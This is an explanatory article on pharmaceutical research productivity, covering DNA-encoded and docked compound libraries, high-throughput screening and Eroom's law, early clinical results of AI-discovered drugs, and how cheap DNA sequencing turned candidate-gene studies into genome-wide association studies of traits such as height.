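Chemists returned to large mixtures once they had found a way to label the molecules. In a DNA-encoded library, each growing molecule carries a strand of DNA, and in every round the chemist extends the strand with a short tag that identifies the building block. In the example with three rounds of 100 blocks, 300 tags can identify all one million compounds. Sydney Brenner and Richard Lerner proposed the idea in 1992, according to *New strategies to enhance the efficiency and precision of drug discovery*, but it became practical for small molecules only later.

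The labels also let chemists test the whole library at once. As *On-DNA photochemical methods for expanding DNA-encoded library (DEL) chemical space* explains, chemists expose the mixture to a target protein, wash away the molecules that do not stick, and copy and sequence the DNA of those that do. This takes a few days and tens of micrograms of protein. *vScreenML v2.0*, a paper on computer screening, puts the practical limit for testing compounds individually at about 2 million, while a DNA-encoded library can hold a billion.

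Many apparent hits fail when chemists remake them without the DNA. Sometimes the sequencing identified the wrong compound, and sometimes the DNA helped the molecule bind to the protein. Other hits do bind to the protein but do not affect its function, which the test does not measure.

Some of the problems of the 1990s have also returned. Chemists making DNA-encoded libraries can use only reactions that leave the DNA intact, which limits the variety of the molecules. Schaub, Lessing and colleagues (2026), in *Toward the Chemoenzymatic Synthesis of DNA-Encoded Libraries*, note that chemists still cannot remove side products and unreacted material. Taylor, Roper and colleagues (2025), in *Design and synthesis of a chemically diverse, lead-like DNA-encoded library*, made libraries of 300,000 and 3 million members with one simple type of reaction, partly because relatively few laboratories make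 or use such libraries. Proteins with smooth surfaces or shallow pockets give compounds little to hold on to, and they remain difficult targets, as Du, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Unleashing the power of DNA-encoded libraries for challenging targets in drug discovery*.

### Docking molecules before making them

Chemical suppliers now also combine building blocks on computers. They list molecules they could make by reliable reactions, and make one only when a customer orders it. One supplier, Enamine, has listed about 29 billion. Researchers search these catalogues by docking, in which a program fits each molecule into a pocket of a protein's three-dimensional structure and scores the fit. They then buy and test a few of the best-scoring molecules.

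Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, and its collaborators have done much of the research on whether larger catalogues give better hits. *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry* summarises an early study in which Lyu and collaborators searched a catalogue of 170 million molecules that chemists could make by 130 known reactions. They tested 44 against AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics, and 549 against the D4 receptor, which responds to the brain chemical dopamine. For AmpC they found a new family of potent inhibitors. So a huge catalogue can contain excellent molecules, but researchers would have to search a smaller one for molecules that act on the same protein to learn whether size was the reason.

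*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a comparison of this kind for a receptor that responds to cannabis-like molecules. One search covered 7 million molecules and the other 2.6 billion, about 370 times as many. The larger search produced about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules and better top scores. In the laboratory, its hits bound more tightly, and some activated the receptor or reduced its activity at very low concentrations. None of the hits from the smaller search measurably affected the receptor's function. Hit rates rose with docking scores, and among the higher scores the larger library did better.

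That is good evidence that the docking score is informative, which it must be for a larger search to help. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search. If a tenth of a library's top molecules bind, a sample of 34 will usually contain one to six that do, so the measured hit rate could easily be as low as 3 percent or as high as 18 percent.

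For larger libraries, even the calculation becomes a bottleneck. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, docking every molecule in a library of 13.2 billion is beyond academic computing resources. The ChemSTEP program therefore uses chemical similarity to decide which molecules to dock first. Its developers stopped one run when it had found an estimated 80 percent of the high-scoring molecules. By then it had found 187 of the 241 that chemists went on to synthesise, which were about one in every 55 million molecules in the library.

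## High-throughput screening and Eroom's law

Drug companies used many of the compounds they made or bought in the 1990s for high-throughput screening, in which robots test a whole library of compounds for an effect on one biological target. Each test became much cheaper, but the cost of developing an approved drug rose. People in the industry still disagree about whether the two trends are connected.

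### How a screen works

Suppose a company wants a pill for diabetes and has reason to think that blocking a certain enzyme will lower blood sugar. This enzyme is called the *target*. Biologists put its gene into cells, which then make the enzyme in large amounts. They purify it and devise an assay, here a chemical test that glows while the enzyme is working.

A robot puts a little of the enzyme into each of the 384 wells of a hand-sized plastic plate. It adds a different compound to each well, and a detector measures the glow. A library of 500,000 compounds fills about 1,300 plates, and a robot that tests 100,000 samples a day can screen them all in five days.

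A compound that makes its well unusually dark counts as a hit, but many hits are false positives. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and the company accepts anything more than three standard deviations darker than average, about 675 of 500,000 useless compounds will qualify by chance. Repeating the test removes nearly all of these, but not the compounds that absorb the light or clump together and trap the enzyme, because they darken the well every time. Biologists therefore run a second assay that works differently, and call the compounds that pass *confirmed hits*.

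Most confirmed hits are too weak to be medicines, so chemists make variants until they have a *lead*, a compound good enough to justify a long programme of improvement. They then improve the lead until it becomes a *clinical candidate*, a compound that has done well enough in animals to try in people. *On drug discovery against infectious diseases and academic medicinal chemistry contributions* contrasts screening, which can cover millions of compounds in a few months, with the "handcrafted" work that follows. When the chemistry is difficult, making a handful of variants of one hit can take months, and a project may need thousands.

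Scannell and Bosley cite a tenfold fall since the mid-1990s in the cost of testing a compound library against a protein. The test is cheap partly because it does not check whether a compound can cross a cell membrane or survive the liver, or whether the protein causes the patient's disease.

### GlaxoSmithKline's antibacterial campaigns

The best-known record of screening results comes from the search for new antibiotics. Scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995, and several companies began searching bacterial genomes for new targets. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) describes seven years of this work at GlaxoSmithKline and its predecessor companies, where researchers evaluated more than 300 genes.

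*Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases* summarises the results. The biologists showed that 160 of the genes were essential to the bacteria. Between 1995 and 2001 the company ran 70 screens of its compound collection. Sixteen screens gave hits and five of those produced leads, a rate of one lead per 14 screens.

Other companies did no better. In slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2014), Patrick Vallance, then GlaxoSmithKline's head of research, reported that Pfizer had obtained four leads from 62 screens. He compared these success rates, about 7 percent, with an industry average of 80 percent. That comparison may exaggerate the gap. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), a widely used model of the industry by Paul, Mytelka and colleagues at Eli Lilly, 80 percent of projects get from a target to a hit, but only 60 percent get as far as a lead. Even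 compared with that 60 percent, the antibacterial screens produced leads about one-eighth as often. AstraZeneca ran another 65 antibacterial screens between 2001 and 2010, according to *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*.

The main problem was finding suitable leads, not the targets. Pompliano, who had worked on the GlaxoSmithKline campaigns, wrote in *Antibacterial discovery: It's not about the target* (2007) that success in finding such leads for any new target had been extremely limited. Payne and colleagues put much of the blame on the compound collection's lack of the right chemical variety and on the difficulty of getting a compound into a bacterium. Gram-negative bacteria are especially hard to enter because they have a second, outer membrane and pumps that push foreign molecules back out.

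Two later reviews agree that the compound collections were poorly suited to finding antibiotics. *Antibacterial Discovery: 21st Century Challenges* calls it a "fatal assumption" that they contained antibiotic-like material, since antibiotics are often larger and more complex than anything chemists can readily make. According to *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery*, companies had chosen compounds with properties that suit most other drugs, but antibiotics do not follow Lipinski's rule of five. The two reviews disagree on whether the library compounds followed that rule.

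A later screen dealt with the problem of entry by testing compounds on live bacteria, so that a compound counted as a hit only if it harmed them. AMR.Solutions (2024), a newsletter on antibiotic development, reports that 48,015 compounds tested against drug-resistant strains of two Gram-negative species yielded two confirmed hits and no leads. In Scannell and Bosley's terms, a test on live bacteria should have higher predictive validity than one on purified protein. The screen still found no leads, which suggests that the low base rate of good compounds was the larger obstacle. However, the sample was small compared with the several million compounds that a large company owns.

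Antibiotics are harder to find by high-throughput screening than most drugs. *High-Throughput Screening of Biodiversity for Antibiotic Discovery* describes the same methods as effective for finding drugs that act on processes in human cells, where the compound does not have to enter a bacterium.

### What Eroom's law states

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) named Eroom's law in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*. They counted biological products such as antibodies among the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved. From 1950 to 2010, approvals per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years:

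approvals per $ billion in year t = approvals per $ billion in 1950 × 2^(−(t − 1950)/9)

Halving every nine years for sixty years makes 6.7 halvings, or a hundredfold fall. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports an 80-fold fall, which would mean a halving every nine and a half years. The number of approvals did not fall over the period, so the whole decline comes from higher spending per drug.

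As Scannell points out, an approval today is not the same as one in the 1960s, and the long series join datasets that have themselves changed. Spending also takes years to produce a drug, although the 2012 paper found a similar trend after allowing for a five-year delay. These weaknesses in the data could not plausibly account for a hundredfold fall.

Robotic screening became common only around 1990, so it cannot explain the first 40 years of the decline. On the trend of halving every nine years, productivity fell about 22-fold in that period. It fell a further 4.7-fold by 2010, so screening did not stop the decline either.

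### What screening could and could not change

Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues proposed four main causes. The first is competition from good, cheap older drugs. They called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because new songs would struggle if everyone already owned the Beatles' records and never tired of them. The second is cautious regulators, who tighten the rules after each safety scandal and rarely loosen them. The third is a tendency to throw money at research, which was easier when research was very profitable. Scannell notes that the industry's net income was roughly twice its research spending in the early 1960s and is now less than that spending.

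Only the fourth cause, which they called the "basic research–brute force" bias, has much to do with screening. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass testing would improve a drug's chances in patients. Cheap assays could not make regulators less strict or old drugs less effective, and they did not make it cheaper to recruit and treat thousands of people in a trial. Laermann-Nguyen and Backfisch (2021) put more weight on technology. In their literature survey, *Innovation crisis in the pharmaceutical industry?*, they found falling success rates and rising development times and costs, and judged the causes to be largely technological.

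The Eli Lilly model shows that a company could save little on screening itself. It estimates the cost of each stage per approved drug, including failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

| Stage | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|
| From target to hit | $94 million |
| From hit to lead | $166 million |
| Improving the lead | $414 million |
| Safety tests before human trials | $150 million |
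| Clinical trials | $906 million |
| Regulatory review | $48 million |

The total is $1,778 million. If the whole first stage became free, the cost of a drug would fall by about 5 percent.

Screening can affect the cost of a new drug much more through the quality of the candidates it supplies than through its own cost. In the model, 34 percent of drugs pass mid-stage trials, the first serious test of whether they work in patients. If better candidates raised that to 50 percent, a company would need fewer of them per approval, and each approved drug would cost a quarter less. If worse candidates lowered it to 25 percent, the cost would rise by 29 percent, far more than free screening could save. The effect of screening therefore depends mainly on whether a compound that works on a purified protein is more or less likely to work in a patient than one that chemists found by older methods.

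### How good disease models get used up

Scannell and Bosley think the tests available to drug companies have got worse. A disease model, such as mice with an infection or rats with high blood pressure, is good if it picks out drugs that work in people. Their explanation is that once those drugs are cheap generics, companies have little use for the model, even though it is as accurate as ever.

Researchers use bad disease models for longer than good ones, because a model that fails to identify a cure leaves the disease untreated and they have nothing better to use. Suppose five diseases have models whose results correlate with those in patients at 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. Once researchers have found treatments for the first two diseases, the average for the other three is 0.33. No model has become worse, but in Scannell and Bosley's calculations a fall of that size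 can cancel a tenfold or larger gain in throughput.

Some of the history fits. Researchers who experimented on patients in the 1950s and 1960s could test few compounds that way, but a patient's response predicts other patients' responses far better than an assay does. Scannell and Bosley add that practising doctors still discover many new uses for drugs, although they have only about a thousand approved compounds to observe. By contrast, *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports no evidence that animal results in stroke carry over to patients, despite massive investment.

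Companies also have little incentive to build better models. Scannell explains that a company can patent a new molecule, but once it shows in patients that a new mechanism works, competitors can use that knowledge without having paid for the model. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, chosen with the help of laboratory and animal models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

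This account is still a hypothesis. Scannell and Bosley criticise people who say that the "low-hanging fruit" has gone and then use the cost of research to measure how hard the remaining discoveries are, which is circular. Their own account avoids the same problem only if somebody measures predictive validity separately, which they admit is very difficult. Their account also does not explain GlaxoSmithKline's results. Scannell lists animal models of bacterial infection as examples of good models, but most of the company's antibacterial projects ended before they had a compound worth giving to an animal.

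### The case for screening

Macarron, Banks and colleagues (2011) replied to the critics in *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research*, aiming to dispel what they called the myths that screening had stifled creativity and contributed to falling productivity. They pointed to approved drugs that began as screening hits, including maraviroc, an HIV drug that blocks a protein the virus uses to enter human cells. *Screening of Big Pharma's Library against Various in-house Biological Targets* calls screening the most effective way of finding hits and leads. Its examples are sitagliptin, a diabetes drug, and rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots.

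Counts of clinical candidates support them up to a point. In *Where Do Recent Small Molecule Clinical Development Candidates Come From?*, Brown and Boström (2018) traced 66 candidates that chemists had described in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*. For 43 percent, chemists started from a compound somebody already knew, and for 29 percent from a high-throughput screen of a general library. When Brown (2023) repeated the exercise with 156 later candidates, the shares were 59 and 21 percent. (With samples of this size, the drop from 29 to 21 percent could easily be chance.)

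These figures probably understate what screening contributes, because some of the known compounds must have come from someone else's earlier screen. But they include only projects that succeeded well enough to publish. They do not show how many screens it took to produce those successes, or whether chemists would have found another starting point without screening.

Screening's defenders also argue that productivity might have fallen further without it. This is plausible for targets such as the one maraviroc blocks, where chemists had no small molecule to start from. As old drugs improved and regulators asked for more evidence, companies had to find new mechanisms, and screening gave them a way to begin. Nobody can measure the benefit, because practically every large company adopted screening, leaving no comparable group without it.

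In *How were new medicines discovered?*, Swinney and Anthony (2011) identified 75 drugs approved by the FDA between 1999 and 2008 that were first in class, meaning that they worked in a new way. Of the 50 that were small molecules, researchers had found 28 through phenotypic screening (looking for a useful effect in cells or animals) and 17 by starting from a target. Of the 164 drugs that followed an existing mechanism, 83 came from targets and 30 from phenotypic screening.

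Critics of screening often cite this as evidence that the target-based approach was a mistake. There are good reasons for caution:

- Drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, so many of those approved by 2008 date from before target-based research was common.
- The count covers successes only. If companies ran far more target-based projects than phenotypic ones, the difference in success rates would be larger than it looks, and if they ran fewer it would be smaller or reversed.
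- The other 25 first-in-class drugs were biological products, which researchers mostly design for a particular target. Adding them to the 17 gives the target-based approach a majority.

The counts also depend on how phenotypic screening is defined. In *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014) extended the period to 2013 and found 113 first-in-class drugs. They attributed 78 to target-based research and only eight to phenotypic screening. They put another 25 in a separate category because chemists had started from compounds with known effects.

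Robots can test compounds on living cells as well as on purified proteins, so neither count compares high with low throughput. Swinney and Anthony's count suggests that a test closer to the disease can make up for testing fewer compounds, but the later count makes that conclusion much less certain.

### The partial recovery since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010, as Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery* puts productivity at about ten new drugs per billion dollars in the 1970s and less than one by 2000, and says the decline may since have stabilised or even reversed. Annual approvals by the FDA's main drug centre fell to 37 in 2022, rose to 55 in 2023, then dropped to 50 in 2024 and the mid-forties in 2025.

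Scannell credits much of the recovery to better predictive validity. Genetic tests can identify patients whose disease has the same simple cause, and researchers can then build a laboratory model of that cause. This works best for rare diseases and some cancers, and has helped much less with common diseases, in which many genes each play a small part. Companies may also have become quicker to stop doubtful projects. If Scannell is right, the recovery supports his view of the decline, because approvals rose when the tests improved. But the shift to rare diseases also means smaller trials and fewer existing drugs to outperform, so better tests may explain only part of the recovery.

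Drugs remain expensive to develop. The best-known estimates differ widely, mainly because they use different samples. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used confidential data from ten companies and estimated $2.6 billion per approved drug. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public accounts for 63 drugs, many from smaller companies, and found a median of $985 million. Both figures include the cost of failures. In a 2025 report on 20 large companies, Deloitte put the average at $2.23 billion for 2024, up from $2.12 billion the year before. The companies' expected return on research rose to 5.9 percent, but without the new obesity and diabetes drugs it would have been 3.8 percent.

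Failed drugs still account for about three quarters of development costs, and about 10 percent of the drugs entering human trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

AI could improve on screening by proposing better molecules or choosing better targets. Scannell expects AI to be helpful but not revolutionary in the near term. The greatest progress has been in chemistry, which is rarely the bottleneck, and the data on poorly treated diseases come largely from the same inadequate models.

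The early trial results are consistent with that. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 21 of 24 such drugs (88 percent) had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with 54 percent in the Eli Lilly model. In the second phase, which tests whether the drug works, four out of ten succeeded, close to the usual rate. With only ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. AI companies may also have started with easier targets.

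The most closely watched of these drugs is rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave it or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and the margins of error overlapped, so a larger trial is needed to establish whether the benefit is real.

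A psoriasis drug called zasocitinib has gone further. It came from a collaboration that relied heavily on computer simulation of how molecules bind, and in December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced success in two late-stage trials. Its target was already a safe choice, because in 2022 regulators had approved another drug that acts on the same protein. The company Recursion took a greater biological risk with REC-994, a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. It had chosen the drug by using AI to analyse images of diseased cells. Early scans of patients looked encouraging, but the longer-term results did not confirm them, and Recursion stopped development in 2025.

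## Cheap DNA sequencing and genome-wide association studies

Geneticists who study common diseases also replaced a few chosen tests with a mass search, and for them the mass search worked much better. Until about 2007, most of them picked a gene they expected to affect the disease and compared it in patients and healthy people. Once they could cheaply examine the whole genome at once, they learned that most of their picks had been wrong.

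### The candidate-gene era

Many antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. So it was reasonable to suspect that people who inherit an unusual version of the transporter's gene are more prone to depression. In the 1990s a laboratory could afford to read that one stretch of DNA in a few hundred people, but not the rest of their DNA. Geneticists called a gene chosen because of such a suspicion a *candidate gene*.

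By 2013, a search for papers on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 hits, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed. Reviewers had pooled the results for 26 of the genes, and seven passed the usual test of statistical significance, which a gene with no effect passes 5 percent of the time. The serotonin transporter gene was one of the seven. One review combined 39 studies of it with a total of 6,836 patients, about 175 per study, and found that the riskier version raised the odds of depression by about 9 percent. A study would need nearly 9,600 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

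If a gene variant accounts for 0.1 percent of the differences between people in their risk of depression, a study of 350 people would detect it about 9 percent of the time. The same study would wrongly find an effect 5 percent of the time for a variant that has none, so a positive result is very weak evidence. A positive result also overstates the variant's effect, because in a sample this small a variant can pass the test only if it appears to explain at least 1.1 percent of the differences, eleven times the true figure. Researchers also often had several outcomes and several ways of analysing them to choose from, as *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* points out, which made false positives more likely.

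In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each for a link with depression. They registered their analyses in advance and used samples ranging from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression and checked whether the genes mattered only for people who had suffered childhood abuse or poverty. They found no clear evidence for any of these effects. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

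Depression does run in families for genetic reasons. Matthew Keller, the project's senior researcher, said in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that a great many variants influence it, each with a minuscule effect. Drugs that block the serotonin transporter can relieve depression, so the experts had been right that the transporter affects mood. But it did not follow that ordinary differences in its gene explain why some people become depressed and others don't.

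### The cost of reading DNA

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked spending at the sequencing centres it funds. Sequencing a human genome cost more than $95 million that year and $525 by 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. The cost fell about 180,000-fold, whereas if it had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, a genome would still have cost about $66,000 in 2022. The steepest fall began in January 2008, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines. These read DNA in shorter pieces, so they must cover each position about 30 times instead of six, but they are so much cheaper to run that the cost per genome still fell sharply.

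DataHub reports that Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, reached $200 a year later. A manufacturer's price may leave out costs that NHGRI counts, such as labour and administration. The official series has no newer figure for comparison. It stops at 2022, as does Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, which republishes it.

NHGRI's $525 figure covers staff, chemicals, machines and the first processing of the data, but not identifying a person's variants or working out what they do.

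Most association studies use genotyping chips instead of sequencing whole genomes. The chips cost less because they read only selected positions, typically hundreds of thousands, where people's DNA commonly differs. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a computer can compare a chip's readings with other people's full sequences and fill in many of the positions in between. Geneticists call this imputation. The UK Biobank, a research project that collected DNA and health records from about 500,000 volunteers, used it to increase the number of testable variants to about 96 million, according to *The UK Biobank resource with deep phenotyping and genomic data*. Cheap sequencing helped association studies indirectly at first, by supplying the full sequences for comparison.

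### How an association study works

A genome-wide association study tests variants across the whole genome for a link with one trait, such as height. At a particular position, some people's DNA has the letter A and other people's has G. Everyone inherits one copy of the position from each parent, so a person has zero, one or two Gs there. The geneticist then fits a regression, which finds the line that best describes how height changes with the number of Gs:

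height = baseline + b × (number of Gs) + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry + everything else

If people with no G average 170.0 centimetres, people with one average 170.1 and people with two average 170.2, then b is 0.1 centimetres. The computer repeats this calculation for every variant, often more than a million times.

With so many tests, the usual 5 percent threshold would be useless, because a million independent variants with no effect would produce about 50,000 false findings. Geneticists therefore divide 5 percent by a million and accept a variant only if chance would produce an association that strong less than 5 times in 100 million (5 × 10⁻⁸). At that threshold, a whole study has about a 5 percent chance of producing even one false finding.

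Differences in ancestry can create misleading associations that are not due to chance. Suppose a variant is more common in the Netherlands than in Portugal. Dutch people are taller on average, and some of the difference may come from diet. In a study that mixes the two countries, the variant will seem to make people taller even if it does nothing. To prevent this, geneticists calculate how similar participants are to one another across the genome and adjust for the main patterns of similarity in the regression, so that in effect they compare Dutch people with other Dutch people.

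The adjustment works well for height and less well for behaviour. According to The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a newsletter article on genetics, one analysis of British data initially attributed 48 to 61 percent of the differences in education and intelligence scores to genes. Adjusting for ancestry and birthplace within the country lowered this to between 32 and 34 percent, and nobody knows whether those adjustments were sufficient. The same adjustments left the height estimate essentially unchanged.

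Finally, geneticists repeat the test in other people. *Meta-Analysis of Genome-Wide Scans for Human Adult Stature Identifies Novel Loci* (2009) tested 299,216 variants in 12,611 adults and found 86 that passed a looser first threshold. It retested 52 of these in another 4,275 people, and then 31 of them in a further 2,912.

### The number of people needed

The sample a study needs depends on how much of the variation in a trait the variant explains. To pass the threshold, the estimated effect must be about 5.45 times its own margin of error (the standard error). That margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so for an even chance of detection

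people needed ≈ 5.45² / share of variation explained ≈ 30 / share of variation explained

Detecting a variant that explains 0.1 percent of the variation therefore takes about 30,000 people, and detecting one that explains 0.01 percent takes about 300,000. For height, if both versions of the variant are equally common, 0.01 percent corresponds to a difference of about one millimetre per copy. An 80 percent chance of detection requires about a third more people, which agrees with the figure of 7,900 that *Human Complex Trait Genetics* gives for a variant that explains 0.5 percent.

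The chance of detection rises steeply around these sample sizes. The chance of detecting the variant that explains 0.1 percent is 6 percent in a study with 15,000 people and 99 percent in one with 60,000. So a field whose samples are somewhat too small finds almost nothing, and researchers can easily conclude that there are no variants to find.

### The yield from larger samples

Height is the best-studied example because it is easy to measure and strongly inherited. The first three association studies together included more than 50,000 people and found 54 regions of DNA that explained about 5 percent of the variation in height, which *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* describes as very discouraging. A 2010 study of more than 180,000 people found 180 regions that explained about 10 percent, as *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports.

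The largest study so far, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022), combined data from 281 studies with about 5.4 million participants, many of them customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. It found 12,111 variants separately associated with height, in 7,209 regions that cover about a fifth of the genome.

| Height studies | People | Regions found | Variation explained |
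|---|---|---|---|
| First three studies | over 50,000 | 54 | about 5% |
| 2010 | over 180,000 | 180 | about 10% |
| Largest before 2022 | up to 700,000 | 712 | about 25% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 7,209 | about 40% |

(The 25 percent is NHGRI's (2019) figure for all the variants that had passed the threshold by then, and the 40 percent applies to people of European ancestry.)

Geneticists consistently found roughly one region linked to height for every thousand people they added, although Yengo and colleagues defined regions more narrowly than some earlier researchers did. The regions found later had smaller effects. Increasing the sample almost eightfold, from 700,000 people to 5.4 million, raised the share of variation in height explained from 25 to 40 percent. The 12,111 variants account for nearly all of the influence that common variants have on height in people of European ancestry, so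 a larger study of people with that ancestry would add little.

These findings have replicated far better than candidate-gene findings did. Yengo and colleagues checked them in 49,160 Estonians. The sample was too small to confirm most variants individually, so they compared the variants' estimated effects in the original and Estonian samples and found a correlation of 0.93.

The same approach has worked for thousands of other traits. The GWAS Catalog, a public database of published associations, contained 71,673 associations in September 2018, according to Database Commons. *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* later reported more than 625,000, from close to 7,000 publications on more than 15,000 traits. In November 2025 the GWAS Catalog announced that the total had passed a million. That total overstates the number of firm discoveries. Bioinformatics Home's *GWAS catalog* notes that the database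 includes associations that chance would produce up to once in 100,000 tests. At that threshold, a study of a million independent variants would yield about ten false associations. Many entries also repeat an earlier finding or record the same stretch of DNA for a related trait.

### From a region of DNA to a mechanism

An association shows that something in a region of DNA probably affects the trait. The regions in the 2022 height study average about 90,000 letters long. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants in a region can show nearly the same association even if only one of them affects the trait. Geneticists have rarely shown that the variant they detected is itself the cause, according to *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature*.

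Researchers still have to work out which variant matters, which gene it affects, in which kind of cell, and what the change does to the body. Genotyping more people helps identify the variant, especially people of different ancestries, who inherit different combinations of neighbouring variants. Answering the other questions requires experiments on cells and animals.

The gene a variant affects is easiest to identify when the variant changes the code for a protein, but this is unusual. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, found that variants in protein-coding DNA account for only about 17 percent of the genetic influence they could measure across 34 traits. The rest comes from noncoding DNA, much of which helps control when and where genes are active. A variant there can affect a distant gene without affecting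 the nearest one.

The gene ACAN is a comparatively easy case because doctors already knew that mutations in it cause short stature. It encodes a protein in cartilage, the tissue from which most bones grow. Yengo and colleagues found 25 separate associations with height within 100,000 DNA letters of one another near this gene, the densest cluster in the genome. They first checked whether one unmeasured variant with a large effect could explain all 25. One candidate was a piece of DNA inside the gene that repeats a different number of times in different people. The 25 variants predicted more than 40 percent of the variation in the number of repeats, but they also explained some variation in height that the repeats did not, and simulations suggested several causes close together. Other researchers had already found variants there that change the protein itself, as well as several stretches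 of DNA that regulate the gene. So even where geneticists knew the right gene in advance, they had to separate the effects of at least three kinds of variant, and for most of the other 7,208 regions they don't know the gene in advance.

Some geneticists have predicted that large enough studies will end up implicating every gene, which would make the results useless as a guide to biology. The height study partly supports this prediction, since a variant chosen at random has a 55 percent chance of lying within 100,000 letters of one associated with height in Europeans. However, the associations cluster near 462 genes that doctors had linked to disorders of skeletal growth, and the more associations a region has, the more likely it is to contain one of those genes. Yengo and colleagues also found that identifying the biological processes involved takes smaller samples than identifying the individual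 genes.

### Missing heritability

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait within a particular population that comes from genetic inheritance. Geneticists traditionally estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share half on average, so if identical twins are much more alike in height than fraternal twins, genes must matter a great deal. This assumes that identical twins do not also have more similar environments than fraternal twins (Young 2019, *Solving the missing heritability problem*).

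Twin and family studies put the heritability of height at about 80 percent. The first association studies explained 5 percent, and geneticists called the gap *missing heritability*. Much of it was due to small samples. Statisticians can estimate the combined influence of all the variants on a chip, without knowing which ones matter, by checking whether unrelated people with more similar DNA are also closer in height. NHGRI puts this estimate at 45 percent for height. The variants identified by the 2022 study explain nearly that much.

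Wainschtein and colleagues looked for the remainder in the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, which include rare variants that chips mostly miss. On average across the 34 traits, the genomes accounted for about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from pairs of relatives in the same project, with 68 percentage points from common variants and 20 from rare ones. For height, DNA explained 71 percent of the variation, compared with 88 percent in the estimate from relatives. For the length of the protective caps on chromosomes, it explained only a third of the heritability estimated from relatives. Several members of the team, including Wainschtein, work for Illumina, which benefits commercially if whole-genome sequencing proves useful.

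Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that both sides of the old argument now say it is over but disagree about who won. The 88 percent is a share of the estimates from relatives, which average about 33 percent of the variation. According to The Infinitesimal, twin studies of similar traits usually give 50 to 60 percent, while three methods that measure DNA directly all give about 30 percent. On this reading, most of the missing heritability never existed, and twin studies wrongly attributed effects of shared environments to shared genes. That is plausible for the average trait but fits height less well, since most of the 80 percent has now been found in DNA.

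Identifying individual rare variants is also much harder than estimating their combined influence. In a somewhat larger sample, Wainschtein and colleagues found 11,243 associations with common variants across the 34 traits and only 886 with rare ones. Even for blood fats, where rare variants were easiest to find, those identified explained little more than a quarter of the total influence of rare variants.

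### Unequal coverage of ancestries

About 76 percent of the people in the 2022 height study had mainly European ancestry. East Asian and Hispanic participants made up about 9 percent each, people of mainly African ancestry 5.5 percent and South Asians 1.4 percent. Separate analyses of each group found 9,863 variants associated with height in Europeans and 69 in South Asians.

The 12,111 variants explain about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry but only about 10 to 20 percent in other groups. The underlying biology seems to be largely the same, because more than 85 percent of the variants found in the other groups closely match one found in Europeans. The groups differ mostly in how common each variant is and which neighbouring variants people inherit with it, so a variant that reliably marks a cause in one population can be a poor marker in another. Wainschtein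 and colleagues also analysed only people of European ancestry. Cheaper sequencing alone will not correct this imbalance, because researchers also have to recruit volunteers from other groups.

### Small effects and drug targets

A drug can have a large effect even when natural variants in the gene it acts on have small ones. A variant may change the amount of a protein by a few percent, while a drug can block nearly all of it. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol substantially by blocking an enzyme, although common variants in the gene for that enzyme make only a small difference. A variant that changes height by a millimetre, or the risk of a disease by 1 percent, can therefore still be useful, though not for predicting on its own what will happen to one person.

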